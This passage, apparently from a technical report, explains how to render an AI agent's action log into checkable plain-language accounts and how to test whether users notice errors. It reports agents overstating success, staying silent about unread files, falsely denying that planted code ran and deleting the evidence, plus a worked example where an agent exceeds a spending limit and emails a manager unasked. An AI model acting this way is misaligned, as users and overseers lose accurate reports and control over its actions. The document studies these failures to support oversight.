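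A second writer helps detect missing events, but it also increases surveillance. A mail gateway logs only emails, but a program that records every process and file on Ana's computer also captures what she does herself. A ledger of model traffic contains her calendar and every message she wrote to the agent. Each of these logs is another target for intruders, and an erasure request has to cover all of them.

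The second writer can keep less data by recording only payments, bookings and emails, and by deleting each entry soon after the two logs are compared. It could also avoid storing readable entries. If the harness and the mail gateway share a secret key and each stores a keyed hash of the recipient's address, the same address produces the same value in both logs. Separate random salts would prevent this comparison. An unmatched value in the gateway's log would show that an email was missing from Ana's log. To find out who received it, someone with the key would still have to test possible addresses, which nobody can do once both sides destroy the key.

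## Turning event records into plain-language accounts

Even a complete, unaltered log is hard for Ana to read. The refused payment in e4 alone has ten fields of JSON, and a longer job can produce hundreds of entries. In *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance*, Kalo and Guha (2025) observe that provenance, the record of how a result came about, is often too detailed for the people who need it. They have built a first prototype of an assistant that works out an explanation with the user.

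A rendering is a plain-language account that a program produces from the event log, unlike e8, which is the agent's own account. A rendering can be wrong even if every event in the log is correct.

### From events to sentences

| Step | What the program decides | A possible error in Ana's account |
|---|---|---|
| Select | Which events to include | It treats emails as routine notifications and drops e7. |
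| Group | Which events to combine | It adds up all calls to the payment tool and reports "two payments, 65 euros in total". |
| Order | Which event comes first | It puts the refused payment after the successful one, so the agent seems to have tried to charge Ana again. |
| Word | Which verb and details to use | It writes "The agent paid 45 euros" because it reads the tool's name and the amount in e4 but not the result. |
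| Link | Which events to cite for each sentence | It cites e8 as proof that the appointment is on Thursday. |

The error in the last row is easy to miss because the sentence is true. The sentence relies on e8, which is only the agent's claim, but the evidence for the appointment is the booking in e5. A program that relies on the agent's claims would also repeat false ones as fact.

Grouping is harder when the log's events don't match anything the user would recognise. If the harness recorded the booking as a dozen network requests, the program would have to work out which requests belong together. *Making Software Meaningful* (Meng, Namazov and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the actions a user sees should also be the events in the log. "Book appointment" would then be one action on Ana's screen and one entry in the log. This would remove much of the guesswork, but the program would still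 have to decide whether e7 was worth mentioning.

### Action strings in WebChallenger

*WebChallenger* (Hwang, Zhang and Padwal, 2026) describes a web-browsing agent of the same name that records its history in fixed phrases, such as `Clicked {elem_name}` or `Entered value of "{input_value}" into {elem_name}`. The program fills in each phrase after the action, because some values, such as the text entered, are known only then, so the phrase describes a completed action rather than a plan.

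WebChallenger's history leaves out failed actions. If a button doesn't respond, for example, the program removes that action from the list of options and asks the model to choose again, up to three times. This is reasonable because the history is meant to help the agent choose its next step, not to serve as an account for users.

If an operator showed Ana this history, it would mislead her in two ways. If the harness treated the refused payment as a failed action, the history would omit e4. If the agent instead clicked a "Pay" button on the clinic's website and the site then refused the payment, the click would still count as a success. The history would contain `Clicked Pay`, and Ana might conclude that she had paid 45 euros. The refusal would appear only in the model's summary of the page, if at all. An account for users therefore needs phrases for outcomes as well as for clicks.

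### Explanations from provenance records

PROV is a standard for provenance records from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). It describes entities (such as documents and data), activities that use or produce them, and agents (the people, organisations or programs responsible). In Ana's case, the payment in e6 would be an activity, the clinic's price an entity it used, and her assistant the responsible agent.

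Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*, generate explanations from such records in four steps:

1. An expert writes a model sentence for each explanation that the law or the business requires.
2. An engineer makes sure that the provenance record contains every fact the sentence needs.
3. A query finds these facts for a particular decision.
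4. A program inserts them into a sentence plan and adapts the wording to the reader.

For example, a rejected credit card applicant would read about "your credit score", while the bank's support staff would read about "the borrower's credit score". Ana and her operator could likewise get different wordings of e4 from the same facts. An earlier case study, *Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance* (Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, 2020), sorted explanations of loan decisions by audience and legal purpose.

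The 2022 paper deliberately avoids generative AI because legally required explanations must be precise and not misleading. Its method therefore requires manual work. In tests with simulated credit card and school admission decisions, development took as little as two hours per sentence. At that rate, an assistant with six tools and five possible outcomes per tool would need thirty sentences, or about 60 hours of work. The tests measured engineering effort, not whether readers understood the explanations.

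PROV can link a sentence to its source, but a link doesn't show that the source supports the sentence. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that PROV can't directly express whether evidence supports or contradicts a claim. A program could write a valid PROV link from "The agent always respected your limit" to e4, even though e4 contradicts the sentence.

Some systems let readers ask questions instead of giving them a finished account. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends PROV to AI agents and includes a chat window where users can ask about the record in ordinary language. This would help Ana if she wondered where the 20 euros went, but she wouldn't know to ask about an email she doesn't know about.

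### Templates, free text and checked slots

A template for a refused payment might look like this:

`The agent tried to pay {amount} to {payee}, but {reason}.`

The program uses this template only if the result field contains "denied". For e4, the template produces "The agent tried to pay 45 euros to the dental clinic, but the payment exceeded your spending limit."

An unconstrained language model might write, "Tuesday was over budget at 45 euros, so the agent went with Thursday." This reads well and all the figures are correct, but Ana would not learn that the agent tried to pay for Tuesday.

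A third method has the model write the sentence and a program fill in the critical facts. The model writes "Before booking Thursday, the agent {e4.outcome}." The program replaces the slot in braces with "tried to pay 45 euros, but your spending limit blocked the payment". The slot has to cover the whole outcome, because if it covered only the amount, the model could write "the agent paid {e4.amount}" and the program would insert the correct amount into a false sentence.

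| Method | Accuracy | Coverage | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | High if the template is right, but a faulty one repeats its error in every account | Only events for which someone has written a template | Clear but repetitive |
| Free text by a model | Any word can be wrong | Any event, including types that nobody foresaw | Usually the most natural |
| Model text with checked slots | Slots are correct, but the words around them can mislead | Events whose facts fit the available slots | Close to free text |

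*Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed robot explanations, which a program produced from a formal knowledge base, with versions reworded by a language model. The reworded versions were shorter, scored better for readability, and stayed close to the originals on a measure of semantic similarity. That measure is too coarse for Ana's payments, because "The agent paid 45 euros" and "The agent tried to pay 45 euros" are similar sentences, but the difference matters to her.

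An operator could reasonably use fixed templates for payments, refusals, permissions and messages to other people, and let a model write the connecting text. If no template fits an event, the program should show the raw entry, because skipping it would hide an event that nobody had planned for.

### How agents misreport their own work

Letting the agent write the account would take less work, since it already writes a closing report, but studies have found false claims in 37% of coding agents' reports and misleading endings in most incomplete file reviews. These studies also include details that matter for checking an account.

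Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that users challenged and agents then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69% overstated success, 13% misreported an observation, 12% gave a faulty technical explanation and 8% credited work to the wrong source, object or version. Some claims fell into more than one group. After a user objected, resolving the problem took another 4.3 user messages on average.

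Some of these errors are easy for a program to catch. For example, one agent added four files to a folder that contained six and reported a total of 14. Errors are harder to catch when the agent did real work but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Another agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong place and reported "Done". A program that only looked for a test run and an upload would have found both and missed the error.

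Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further an agent's actions depart from its plan, the more its report tends to resemble that plan. When agents followed their plans, their reports resembled the logged actions more. The comparison covers only broad types of action, such as reading and writing, and does not show whether the agents' statements were false. But if the pattern holds for errands, e8 is least informative when Ana most needs to know what changed.

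*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* distinguishes false claims from silence. Across all models, agents that had left files unread explicitly claimed a full review in 53% of cases, didn't mention the gap in 28% and admitted it in 20%. Claude Fable 5 made a false claim in 74% of its incomplete runs and didn't mention the gap in 2%, while Grok-4.6 made a false claim in 10% and didn't mention the gap in 66%. A program that checks only for false claims would therefore catch most of Fable's misleading reports but few of Grok's. Agents that made false claims also missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

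Agents can also leave things they noticed out of their reports. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) examined agents where a program can load a planted file instead of the software library it expects. The planted code ran in 62 trials. The agents expressed awareness of a risk in 46 of these trials, but mentioned the security issue in only 13 final reports. Some final reports falsely denied that the code had run. Some agents also deleted or overwrote the file that showed it had run, so the folder's final state wasn't reliable evidence either. Independent file system logs preserved what had happened.

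These studies measure agents' accounts of their own work. A separate model that summarises a finished log might do better, because it can process the whole log and take longer to do so, but its text needs the same checks.

### Keeping the record authoritative

Four rules make an account checkable:

1. Every factual sentence cites the events it relies on.
2. A program compares amounts, names, times and outcomes with the cited events.
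3. The operator stores the account together with the version of the template or model that produced it and the chain head of the log it describes.
4. If the account and the log disagree, the log takes precedence and the operator corrects the account.

A stored sentence about e4 might look like this:

```json
{
  "sentence": "The agent tried to pay 45 euros, but your spending limit refused the payment.",
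  "events": ["e4"],
  "slots": {
    "amount": "e4.arguments.amount",
    "outcome": "e4.result.status"
  },
  "template": "payment-denied, version 3",
  "describes": {"entries": 8, "chain_head": "h_8"}
}
```

The checking program first verifies that the log has eight entries and ends in h_8. It then reads the two fields from e4, finds "45.00 EUR" and "denied", fills in version 3 of the template and compares the result with the stored sentence. If someone has changed "tried to pay" to "paid", the comparison fails.

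The program can't check free text by regenerating it, because a model may word the same facts differently the next time. It has to extract the values from the stored text and compare them with the event record. Storing the model's version still helps the operator find other accounts with the same fault. Recording how a text was generated is a practice that predates AI agents. *Non-repudiable provenance for clinical decision support systems* (2020) describes a server that records the template and inserted values used to produce each document.

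The chain head shows which state of the log an account describes. If the operator later appends e9 to correct the fee, the old account still correctly describes the log up to e8, but Ana needs a new one. The fourth rule settles disagreements between the account and the log, but not between the log and outside records. If Ana's manager asks to have their details erased, the operator has to delete them from stored accounts as well as from e7.

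Words such as "done" or "as you asked" have no field to compare, so an operator may want a second model to check them. Yang and colleagues built such a checker, FaithDetector, with GPT-6 Astra and instructions based on their types of misreport. They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 reports:

| Checker | Unfaithful claims it flagged | Share of its alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Same model with a one-sentence request | 60% | 79% |
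| FaithDetector | 87% | 91% |

The detailed instructions helped, but FaithDetector still missed about one in eight unfaithful claims. The test reports came from the same collection of coding sessions as the examples the instructions were based on, so FaithDetector may do worse on errands.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had less success with a smaller model. It marked 67% of 99 sampled claims as supported by the log, while a human reader marked 36%. In one example, an agent reported that all tests had passed, but its log showed only searches through test files and no test run. An operator should therefore compare a checker's verdicts with human judgments before relying on it, and use ordinary code wherever a claim can be compared with a field in the log.

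### Errors that pass the checks

All these checks start from the sentences in the account, so they can't find an event that the account leaves out. If it omits e7, every remaining sentence may still be accurate. The program therefore also needs to check from the log to the account. It can require a sentence for every payment, refusal, approval and message to another person, and list any events that the account leaves out. For Ana, the list might contain only the calendar query in e2. In a session with hundreds of actions, the list would be too long to read, so the choice of mandatory events matters more.

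Emphasis is harder to check. An account can include both e4 and e7, with no wrong amounts, but mention e7 only in half a sentence after three paragraphs about the appointment, or describe e4 as "a payment issue that was resolved". An operator can limit the problem by using fixed wording and a fixed position for certain events, such as a separate heading for anything the user did not request. But someone still has to decide what belongs under that heading. A simple rule could flag every email to a person Ana hasn't named, but it would also flag a harmless reply to the clinic's receptionist.

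No event can support the claim "Nothing else was sent". Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich treat a claim such as "I did not modify the config" as supported if no log entry touches that file. This is sensible for a study of logs, but it proves the claim only if the log is complete. The program should therefore write "The log contains no other emails", which it can check. It should write "The agent sent no other emails" only if complete outside records support it.

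### Stated reasons

Ana will probably want to know why the agent emailed her manager. Suppose the log contains a sentence the model generated along with the tool call: "Her manager should know that she will be away." WebChallenger records a reason like this with each action. Even if nobody has changed the sentence, it doesn't prove that the agent sent the email for this reason.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and the rates may be different for current ones, but an operator has no good reason to assume that a logged explanation includes everything that influenced an action.

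Logged reasoning is still worth keeping because, in the trials with planted code, it often contained a warning that the final report lacked. But the log may hold very little of it. Only 11.5% of the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained separate reasoning entries. The median entry was 40 characters long, which suggests that the entries were summaries.

A rendering can also state a cause that the records don't support. In a case from Yang and colleagues, a delegated assessment suggested that one audio component might not be receiving sound. The agent's final report presented that component as the cause of the silence, although no test had isolated it. A program could make the same mistake with Ana's log by turning the link from e4 to e5 into "The agent booked Thursday because the payment failed". *Agent libOS* (2026) describes the causal links in its system for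 running agents only as structural relations between records, and for such links "after" is usually a safer word than "because".

The program can use "because" when a fixed rule determined the outcome. For example, anyone can check the sentence "The payment was refused because 45 euros is more than the spending limit of 30." For the agent's decision in e7, the program should write, "The agent gave this reason: 'Her manager should know that she will be away.'" Finding out whether something in the run actually influenced that decision requires forks, which rerun the agent from an earlier point with that thing changed.

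### When people approve what they cannot read

People who rely on a false account of an action can approve something they didn't intend. In February 2025, attackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, a theft the FBI attributed to North Korea. Several people had to approve each transfer from the exchange's wallet, and they used a web interface from the company Safe. The attackers had planted code in that interface that displayed a routine transfer but sent different data for signing. The approvers signed on separate hardware devices, which did not explain in plain terms what the data would do. The signatures were genuine, so the blockchain carried out what the approvers had signed, which gave the attackers control of the wallet.

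Two Ethereum standards aim to make signing readable. EIP-712, first proposed in 2017, organises the data into named fields with fixed types, such as a recipient and an amount. The user signs this hash:

H(0x1901 || domain hash || message hash)

The domain hash identifies the application, and the message hash covers the fields and their types. A device can therefore display the fields and compute the hash from the same data. But Safe already used EIP-712 at the time of the theft. One field in its messages contains instructions for another program as raw bytes, so a person can read the field's name without understanding its content.

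ERC-7730, proposed in 2024, addresses this gap with description files that specify how a wallet should display such instructions. A file might convert a string of bytes into "Send 20 tokens to" a named recipient. Because these files are fixed templates, the user sees only raw data when a program has no file, and a false file produces a false description. The wallet therefore needs a trustworthy source for the files.

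The same risk would arise if Ana approved payments on her phone. If the harness sent the phone the sentence "Pay 20 euros to the clinic" with the hash of a 45-euro payment, she could sign the wrong payment. The phone should receive the payment data itself and produce both the sentence and the hash from it. An error here is more serious than one in a later account, because Ana's approval allows the payment to go ahead.

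### Two accounts of the same errand

This is a faithful account of e1 to e8:

| Sentence | Events | Note |
|---|---|---|
| "Your dentist appointment is now Thursday at 15:00, and the agent paid the clinic 20 euros." | e5, e6 | It relies on the booking and the payment, not on the agent's message in e8. |
| "The agent also emailed your manager that you will be away. The log contains no request from you for this email." | e1, e7 | The email comes early in the account, and the second sentence claims only what the log can show. |
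| "Before booking Thursday, the agent tried to pay 45 euros, the clinic's price for Tuesday. You had allowed up to 30 euros, and the spending limit refused the payment." | e1, e3, e4 | "Tried" and "refused" match the result in e4. The price in e3 connects the amount with Tuesday. |
| "To find a time, it read your calendar and asked the clinic for prices." | e2, e3 | Ana learns which of her data the agent used. |
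| "The agent's closing message mentioned the appointment but not the email or the refused payment." | e4, e7, e8 | It treats e8 as something the agent wrote and points out what it left out. |

The next account also cites all eight events, and every amount in it is correct:

| Sentence | Events | What misleads |
|---|---|---|
| "As you asked, your appointment is now Thursday at 15:00." | e1, e5, e8 | "As you asked" is true of the appointment but sets a reassuring tone for everything that follows. |
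| "The agent compared your free times with the clinic's prices and booked the cheaper slot." | e2, e3, e5 | The agent did book the cheaper slot, but only after it had tried to pay for the dearer one. |
| "Your spending limit was active throughout, and you paid 10 euros less than you had allowed." | e1, e4, e6 | The sentence cites e4 but hides the attempt to pay 45 euros. |
| "The agent also let your workplace know." | e7 | It presents the email as a service and leaves out who received it and that Ana never asked for it. |

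With mandatory templates for refusals and outgoing messages, the second account would have to include the words "tried to pay 45 euros" and "emailed your manager", but both could still appear at the bottom.

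## What non-technical readers understand and overlook

An accurate account can still leave Ana with false beliefs. She may stop reading after the sentence about her appointment, or remember the 45 euros but forget that the spending limit blocked it. Researchers have only begun to test what people understand from an agent's record, and have rarely tested people without technical training.

### Three studies of finished runs

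In three studies, people judged work that an agent had already finished. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked staff of a large technology firm whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. Participants saw either the agent's full trace or the trace plus a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had weekly users of AI agents review an agent's work on office tasks, such as screening CVs, in a chat window or with an added diagram of the agent's steps. *HANSEL* (2026) compares a chat window that lists source links with a tool that picks out the web pages an answer depends on and highlights the relevant passages. Participants in that study could also correct the agent's answer.

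The table gives the result with the simpler display first, then with the richer one. The counts for two of the studies are derived from the percentages and averages they report.

| | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | *HANSEL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 12 | 20 | 14 |
| Faulty work recognised or corrected | 13 of 24, then 13 of 24 | 7 of 23, then 15 of 23 | 17 of 28, then 19 of 28 |
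| Correct work accepted | 22 of 24, then 24 of 24 | Not tested | 25 of 28, then 27 of 28 |
| Average time | 233 seconds, then 221 | Not measured | 168 seconds, then 130 (correct final answers only) |
| Confidence, out of 7 | 4.2, then 4.6 | Not measured | 4.8, then 6.1 |

Only *HANSEL* included many people from outside computing. Seven of its 14 participants came from fields such as law and business, though all were recruited from a research university. The earlier *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) used even more specialised readers, with four graduate students and two research scientists looking for the errors in failed runs. None of the three studies in the table planted a refused payment or an unrequested message, so they don't measure how many people would notice e4 or e7. Participants also knew they were supposed to check, which Ana may not bother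 to do.

### Why reviewers miss errors

The checklist didn't help Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants recognise more wrong answers, but it made them more confident in their mistakes. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 3.6 with the plain trace and 4.8 with the checklist. *HANSEL* also raised confidence far more clearly than accuracy, for which the difference was too small to rule out chance. An operator that chose between accounts by asking users only whether they liked them or felt sure of them could easily pick a worse one.

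Wu and colleagues' diagram helped mainly when the error changed the visible structure of the work. One agent never wrote a list of non-fiction books to a third spreadsheet tab, and all five people who had the diagram noticed the missing branch. Another agent read the existing customer reviews but didn't use them to filter out duplicates, and only two of six people noticed. However, every run in this study contained an error, so a participant who distrusted every run would have scored perfectly.

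Participants who compared the agent's output with something else, such as the original request, judged 17 of 23 runs correctly, while those who looked only at the output judged one run in ten correctly. One participant who looked only at the output saw three CVs in the folder and three rows in the results, and assumed the agent had done its job. The participants who chose to compare may have been more careful to begin with, so the difference in accuracy could overstate the benefit of comparing.

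A plausible sequence of steps can also hide an error. In an earlier experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three summary designs. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart, 52% with a cited text and 65% with a checklist, although the tasks differed between designs. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. Ana might react the same way to "The agent compared your free times with the clinic's prices and booked the cheaper slot."

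Showing non-technical readers the raw log would not ensure that they understand what an agent did. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), one participant mistook a text description of a web page's structure for the agent's reasoning, then incorrectly described what the agent had done.

### Evidence from printed ballots

Experiments with voting machines are a useful comparison because a voter, like Ana, gives a machine instructions and gets a readable record to check. For *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020), Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues set up mock polling places in two public libraries. The 241 participants chose candidates on a screen, and the machine printed a ballot with one contest changed. Without prompting, 40% looked over the printout and 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong.

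The printout was not too hard to check. In *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (Kortum et al., 2022), participants who were required to compare their ballots with a list of the candidates they were to vote for made four errors in 1,440 contests. *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore, 2020) concluded that voters mostly can verify their ballots, but mostly don't. Princeton CITP's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* reports observations of a real polling place, where half the voters didn't inspect their printout and the others spent an average of 3.9 seconds on 18 contests.

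A spoken reminder raised the reporting rate in Bernhard and colleagues' study to only 14% on average. The rate reached 73% among voters who were reminded after voting, were given a written list of candidates to vote for, and kept to that list. This suggests that an operator should give Ana something to compare the account with, rather than just urge her to read it. The simplest option is to display her own request from e1 beside the account. Her task is still harder than a voter's, because nothing in the request suggests an email.

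### What a "verified" badge would tell Ana

Browsers used to show a padlock when the connection to a website was encrypted. Encryption protects data on its way to the site, but the site itself can still be fraudulent. In *It builds trust with the customers*, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark surveyed 1,880 Chrome users in the US about the icon. Only 11% thought it meant just that the connection was secure, while 74% thought it meant that "the website is secure" and 51% that it was safe to enter data there.

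Google announced the padlock's replacement in *An Update on the Lock Icon* (Chromium Blog, 2023). It pointed out that nearly all phishing sites used encrypted connections and so also displayed the padlock (quoted by 9to5Google). Chrome's developers chose the new icon, which resembles a settings control, partly because it "does not imply 'trustworthy'" (quoted in Helme's *It's been a really long time coming*).

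Ana may make the same mistake if her account has a "verified" badge. The hash check shows that nobody has changed the entries since an outside party stored the chain head. She may think it shows that the agent acted properly, but the check succeeds on a log that contains both e4 and e7. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) recommends never using "verified" on its own, and stating who checked what, with which evidence, and how independent the checker was.

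| Wording | What Ana might wrongly believe |
|---|---|
| "Verified" | The agent did what she asked. |
| "Verified record" | The record is true and complete. |
| "Chain head h_8 confirmed" | Almost anything, because she doesn't know the term. |
| "Nobody has changed this record since noon on 7 October." | The record lists everything the agent did. |
| "Nobody has changed this record since noon on 7 October. It may not list everything the agent did. This check does not tell you whether the agent followed your instructions." | Probably the least, if she reads all of it. |

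The last wording is the best of these, but it is too long for a badge, so it belongs in the detailed view, next to the name of the party that holds the chain head. The time shown must be when that party received the chain head. The main account needs no badge when the check succeeds. If the check fails, a prominent warning should appear: "This record does not match the fingerprint stored on 7 October. Do not rely on it until the company has explained why." This wording allows for a software fault as well as tampering.

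The padlock survey supports putting the explanation in a second panel. Users who had noticed the padlock or its absence felt reassured after seeing Chrome's more detailed panel, though this doesn't show that they understood it. None of the wordings above has been tested with users.

### Arranging the account

A plain-language record should list emails, payments and refusals first. None of the studies compared different orders, but many of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants concentrated on the final result, and one of Wu and colleagues' participants skipped a spreadsheet because it was long. Ana may never reach the email to her manager if it is listed after the calendar query.

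Details should be one tap away from each sentence. *HANSEL*'s tool cut the material from 497 pages to 227 across 96 tasks, and people reached correct answers faster with it. But a language model chose the pages and missed about 14% of the relevant ones, so fixed rules should decide which events appear in Ana's account.

Refused, uncertain and unrequested actions need separate labels because Ana would respond to each differently. "Refused" on e4 means that no money moved. "Outcome unknown", on a payment interrupted by a crash, means she should check her bank statement, and "You did not ask for this" on e7 means she should speak to her manager. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' checklist similarly distinguished requirements that the agent had met, contradicted or left unknown. They suspect that its green ticks contributed to false confidence, since a tick appeared even when the agent wrongly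 claimed to have met a requirement. The account should therefore mark only exceptions.

Some readers would rather ask questions than read. *Atlas* (2026), a system for reviewing long research runs, lets users ask about each step as they review it. Several participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study wanted to question the agent directly, though one thought that searching the trace in ordinary language would add ambiguity. The account could offer Ana ready-made questions, such as "Did the agent contact anyone I hadn't named?" A program can answer this from the log, and reading the question gives Ana an idea of what to look for.

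Long runs need grouping. The runs in *Atlas*'s user study lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 items each, such as retrieved papers and notes. The system arranges them as a path of steps, with branches for directions the agent ruled out or postponed. That suits research better than errands. If Ana's agent planned a family reunion in 3,000 events, the account could start with totals:

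- 2,981 searches and page views
- 14 completed payments
- 3 messages to people Ana hadn't named
- 2 refused payments

A program can check that the totals add up to 3,000, so no event is left out. The account would then describe the last 19 events individually. If there were 400 payments, it could list only those above an amount Ana sets, but it should also give the total for each payee, or an agent could hide a large payment by splitting it.

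### Views for different readers

Shi and DiFranzo argue that one trace rarely suits every audience, so they propose separate views that use the same identifier for the same action. Ana's errand might appear as follows.

| Reader | What the view contains |
|---|---|
| Ana | The appointment, the payment, the refusal, the email, and what she can still change |
| Operator's developers | All events, with errors, prompts and software versions |
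| Auditor | The 30-euro permission, the rule that refused e4, versions, approvals and any overrides |
| Ana's manager | The email in e7, the claimed authority for it, the responsible company, and how to correct or dispute it |

The manager's view of the log matters because the manager never used the agent and may not know that an agent wrote the email. That view must not reveal that Ana was seeing a dentist. Separate views give the operator more chances to leave something out, so each should show how many events the log contains and how many the reader can see. Shi and DiFranzo have not tested their proposal on users.

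### Do reviewable logs shift the blame to users?

Shi and DiFranzo object to relying on logs mainly because users then have to find errors when it is too late to prevent them. By the time Ana reads about e7, her manager already has the email. The operator saves the cost of supervising the agent and can point out that Ana had access to the record.

They support this with a review of 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly described traces or monitoring, but only six clearly described a checkpoint before a consequential action, two a way to repair the damage and one a way for people to challenge what happened. A single researcher did the coding, and the agents may have safeguards that the documents don't mention. The ballot studies also support the objection, since most people don't check even a short record. So does the experiment by Dai and colleagues, in which a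 human panel missed most of the altered records.

The agent can ask Ana to confirm before it emails anyone she hasn't named, which would probably have stopped e7. But if it asks about every step, she will start approving without reading, so it should ask only before actions that could do serious harm or are hard to undo.

Programs can also do much of the reading. The operator can have a program check every run for refused payments and messages to unnamed people, and notify Ana only when it finds one. This works for any logged event that a rule can describe.

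Even a few attentive readers can expose a repeated fault. If the same unwanted email went out for 1,000 customers and 6.6% complained, the rate in the ballot study, the operator would receive 66 complaints. Somebody would still have to count them, and relying on a few attentive readers does little to protect a customer whose agent makes a mistake only once.

Finally, a log is worth keeping even if Ana opens it only when she has a dispute with the clinic, but that doesn't make her responsible for reading it. The objection is valid for operators that offer a log as their only safeguard. If Ana doesn't respond to an account of what the agent did, the operator should not treat her silence as approval.

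### A test for Ana's account

Operators should test a rendering on people who resemble their customers before using it. The test in *AgentGUI* (2026) is a starting point. Eight participants answered 14 or 15 questions about each agent run, taking an average of 90 seconds per question with the new interface and 145 with an existing one.

For Ana's errand, participants would first write down everything the agent did that involved money or other people. Only then would they see specific questions, because "Did the agent email your manager?" gives away the answer. The record fixes the correct answers:

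| Question | Correct answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| When is the appointment? | Thursday at 15:00 | e5 |
| How much did the agent pay the clinic? | 20 euros | e6 |
| Did the agent try to spend more than you allowed? | Yes, it tried to pay 45 euros | e1, e4 |
| Did that payment go through? | No | e4 |
| Whom did the agent email? | Your manager | e7 |
| Did you ask for that email? | The log contains no such request | e1, e7 |
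| Did the agent do anything that isn't in the log? | The log can't show this | None |
| What does the hash check show? | Nobody has changed the entries since the stated time | Stored chain head |

The operator should report the results for each question separately. A reader could score six out of eight and still miss the attempted overspending and the email, the two things Ana most needs to know.

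A second part tests whether people notice errors. Each participant gets one account, along with Ana's request and access to the log entries, and answers two questions.

| Account | Does it match the log? | Did the agent do anything Ana hadn't allowed or requested? |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful account of e1 to e8 | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but with "paid 45 euros" for e4 | No | Yes |
| The same, but without the email | No | Yes |
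| The same, but with "emailed your manager, as you asked" | No | Yes |
| Faithful account of an errand without e4 and e7 | Yes | No |

The detection rate is the share of faulty accounts that participants flag as not matching the log. The false-alarm rate is the share of faithful accounts they flag. The operator needs both, because accounts that made participants suspicious of everything would also produce a high detection rate. The second question needs its own false-alarm rate, which comes from the errand in the last row.

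Participants also rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 7, and the program records how long they take. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a new design can save time but raise confidence in wrong answers. The operator should not count such a design as an improvement.

These tests measure what people can do when asked to check. To see what people do unprompted, the operator should send the account to another group as an ordinary notification, without mentioning errors, and record how many open it and object to the email. The operator should also test readers who see only e8 and readers who see the misleading account from the previous section. If these readers answer the questions about e4 and e7 as well as readers of the faithful account do, they are probably guessing, and the questions need rewriting.

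A dozen participants would be too few. If each person judged one faulty account, the operator would need about 150 people for each design to reliably detect an increase from 60% to 75% in the share of faulty accounts that people catch.
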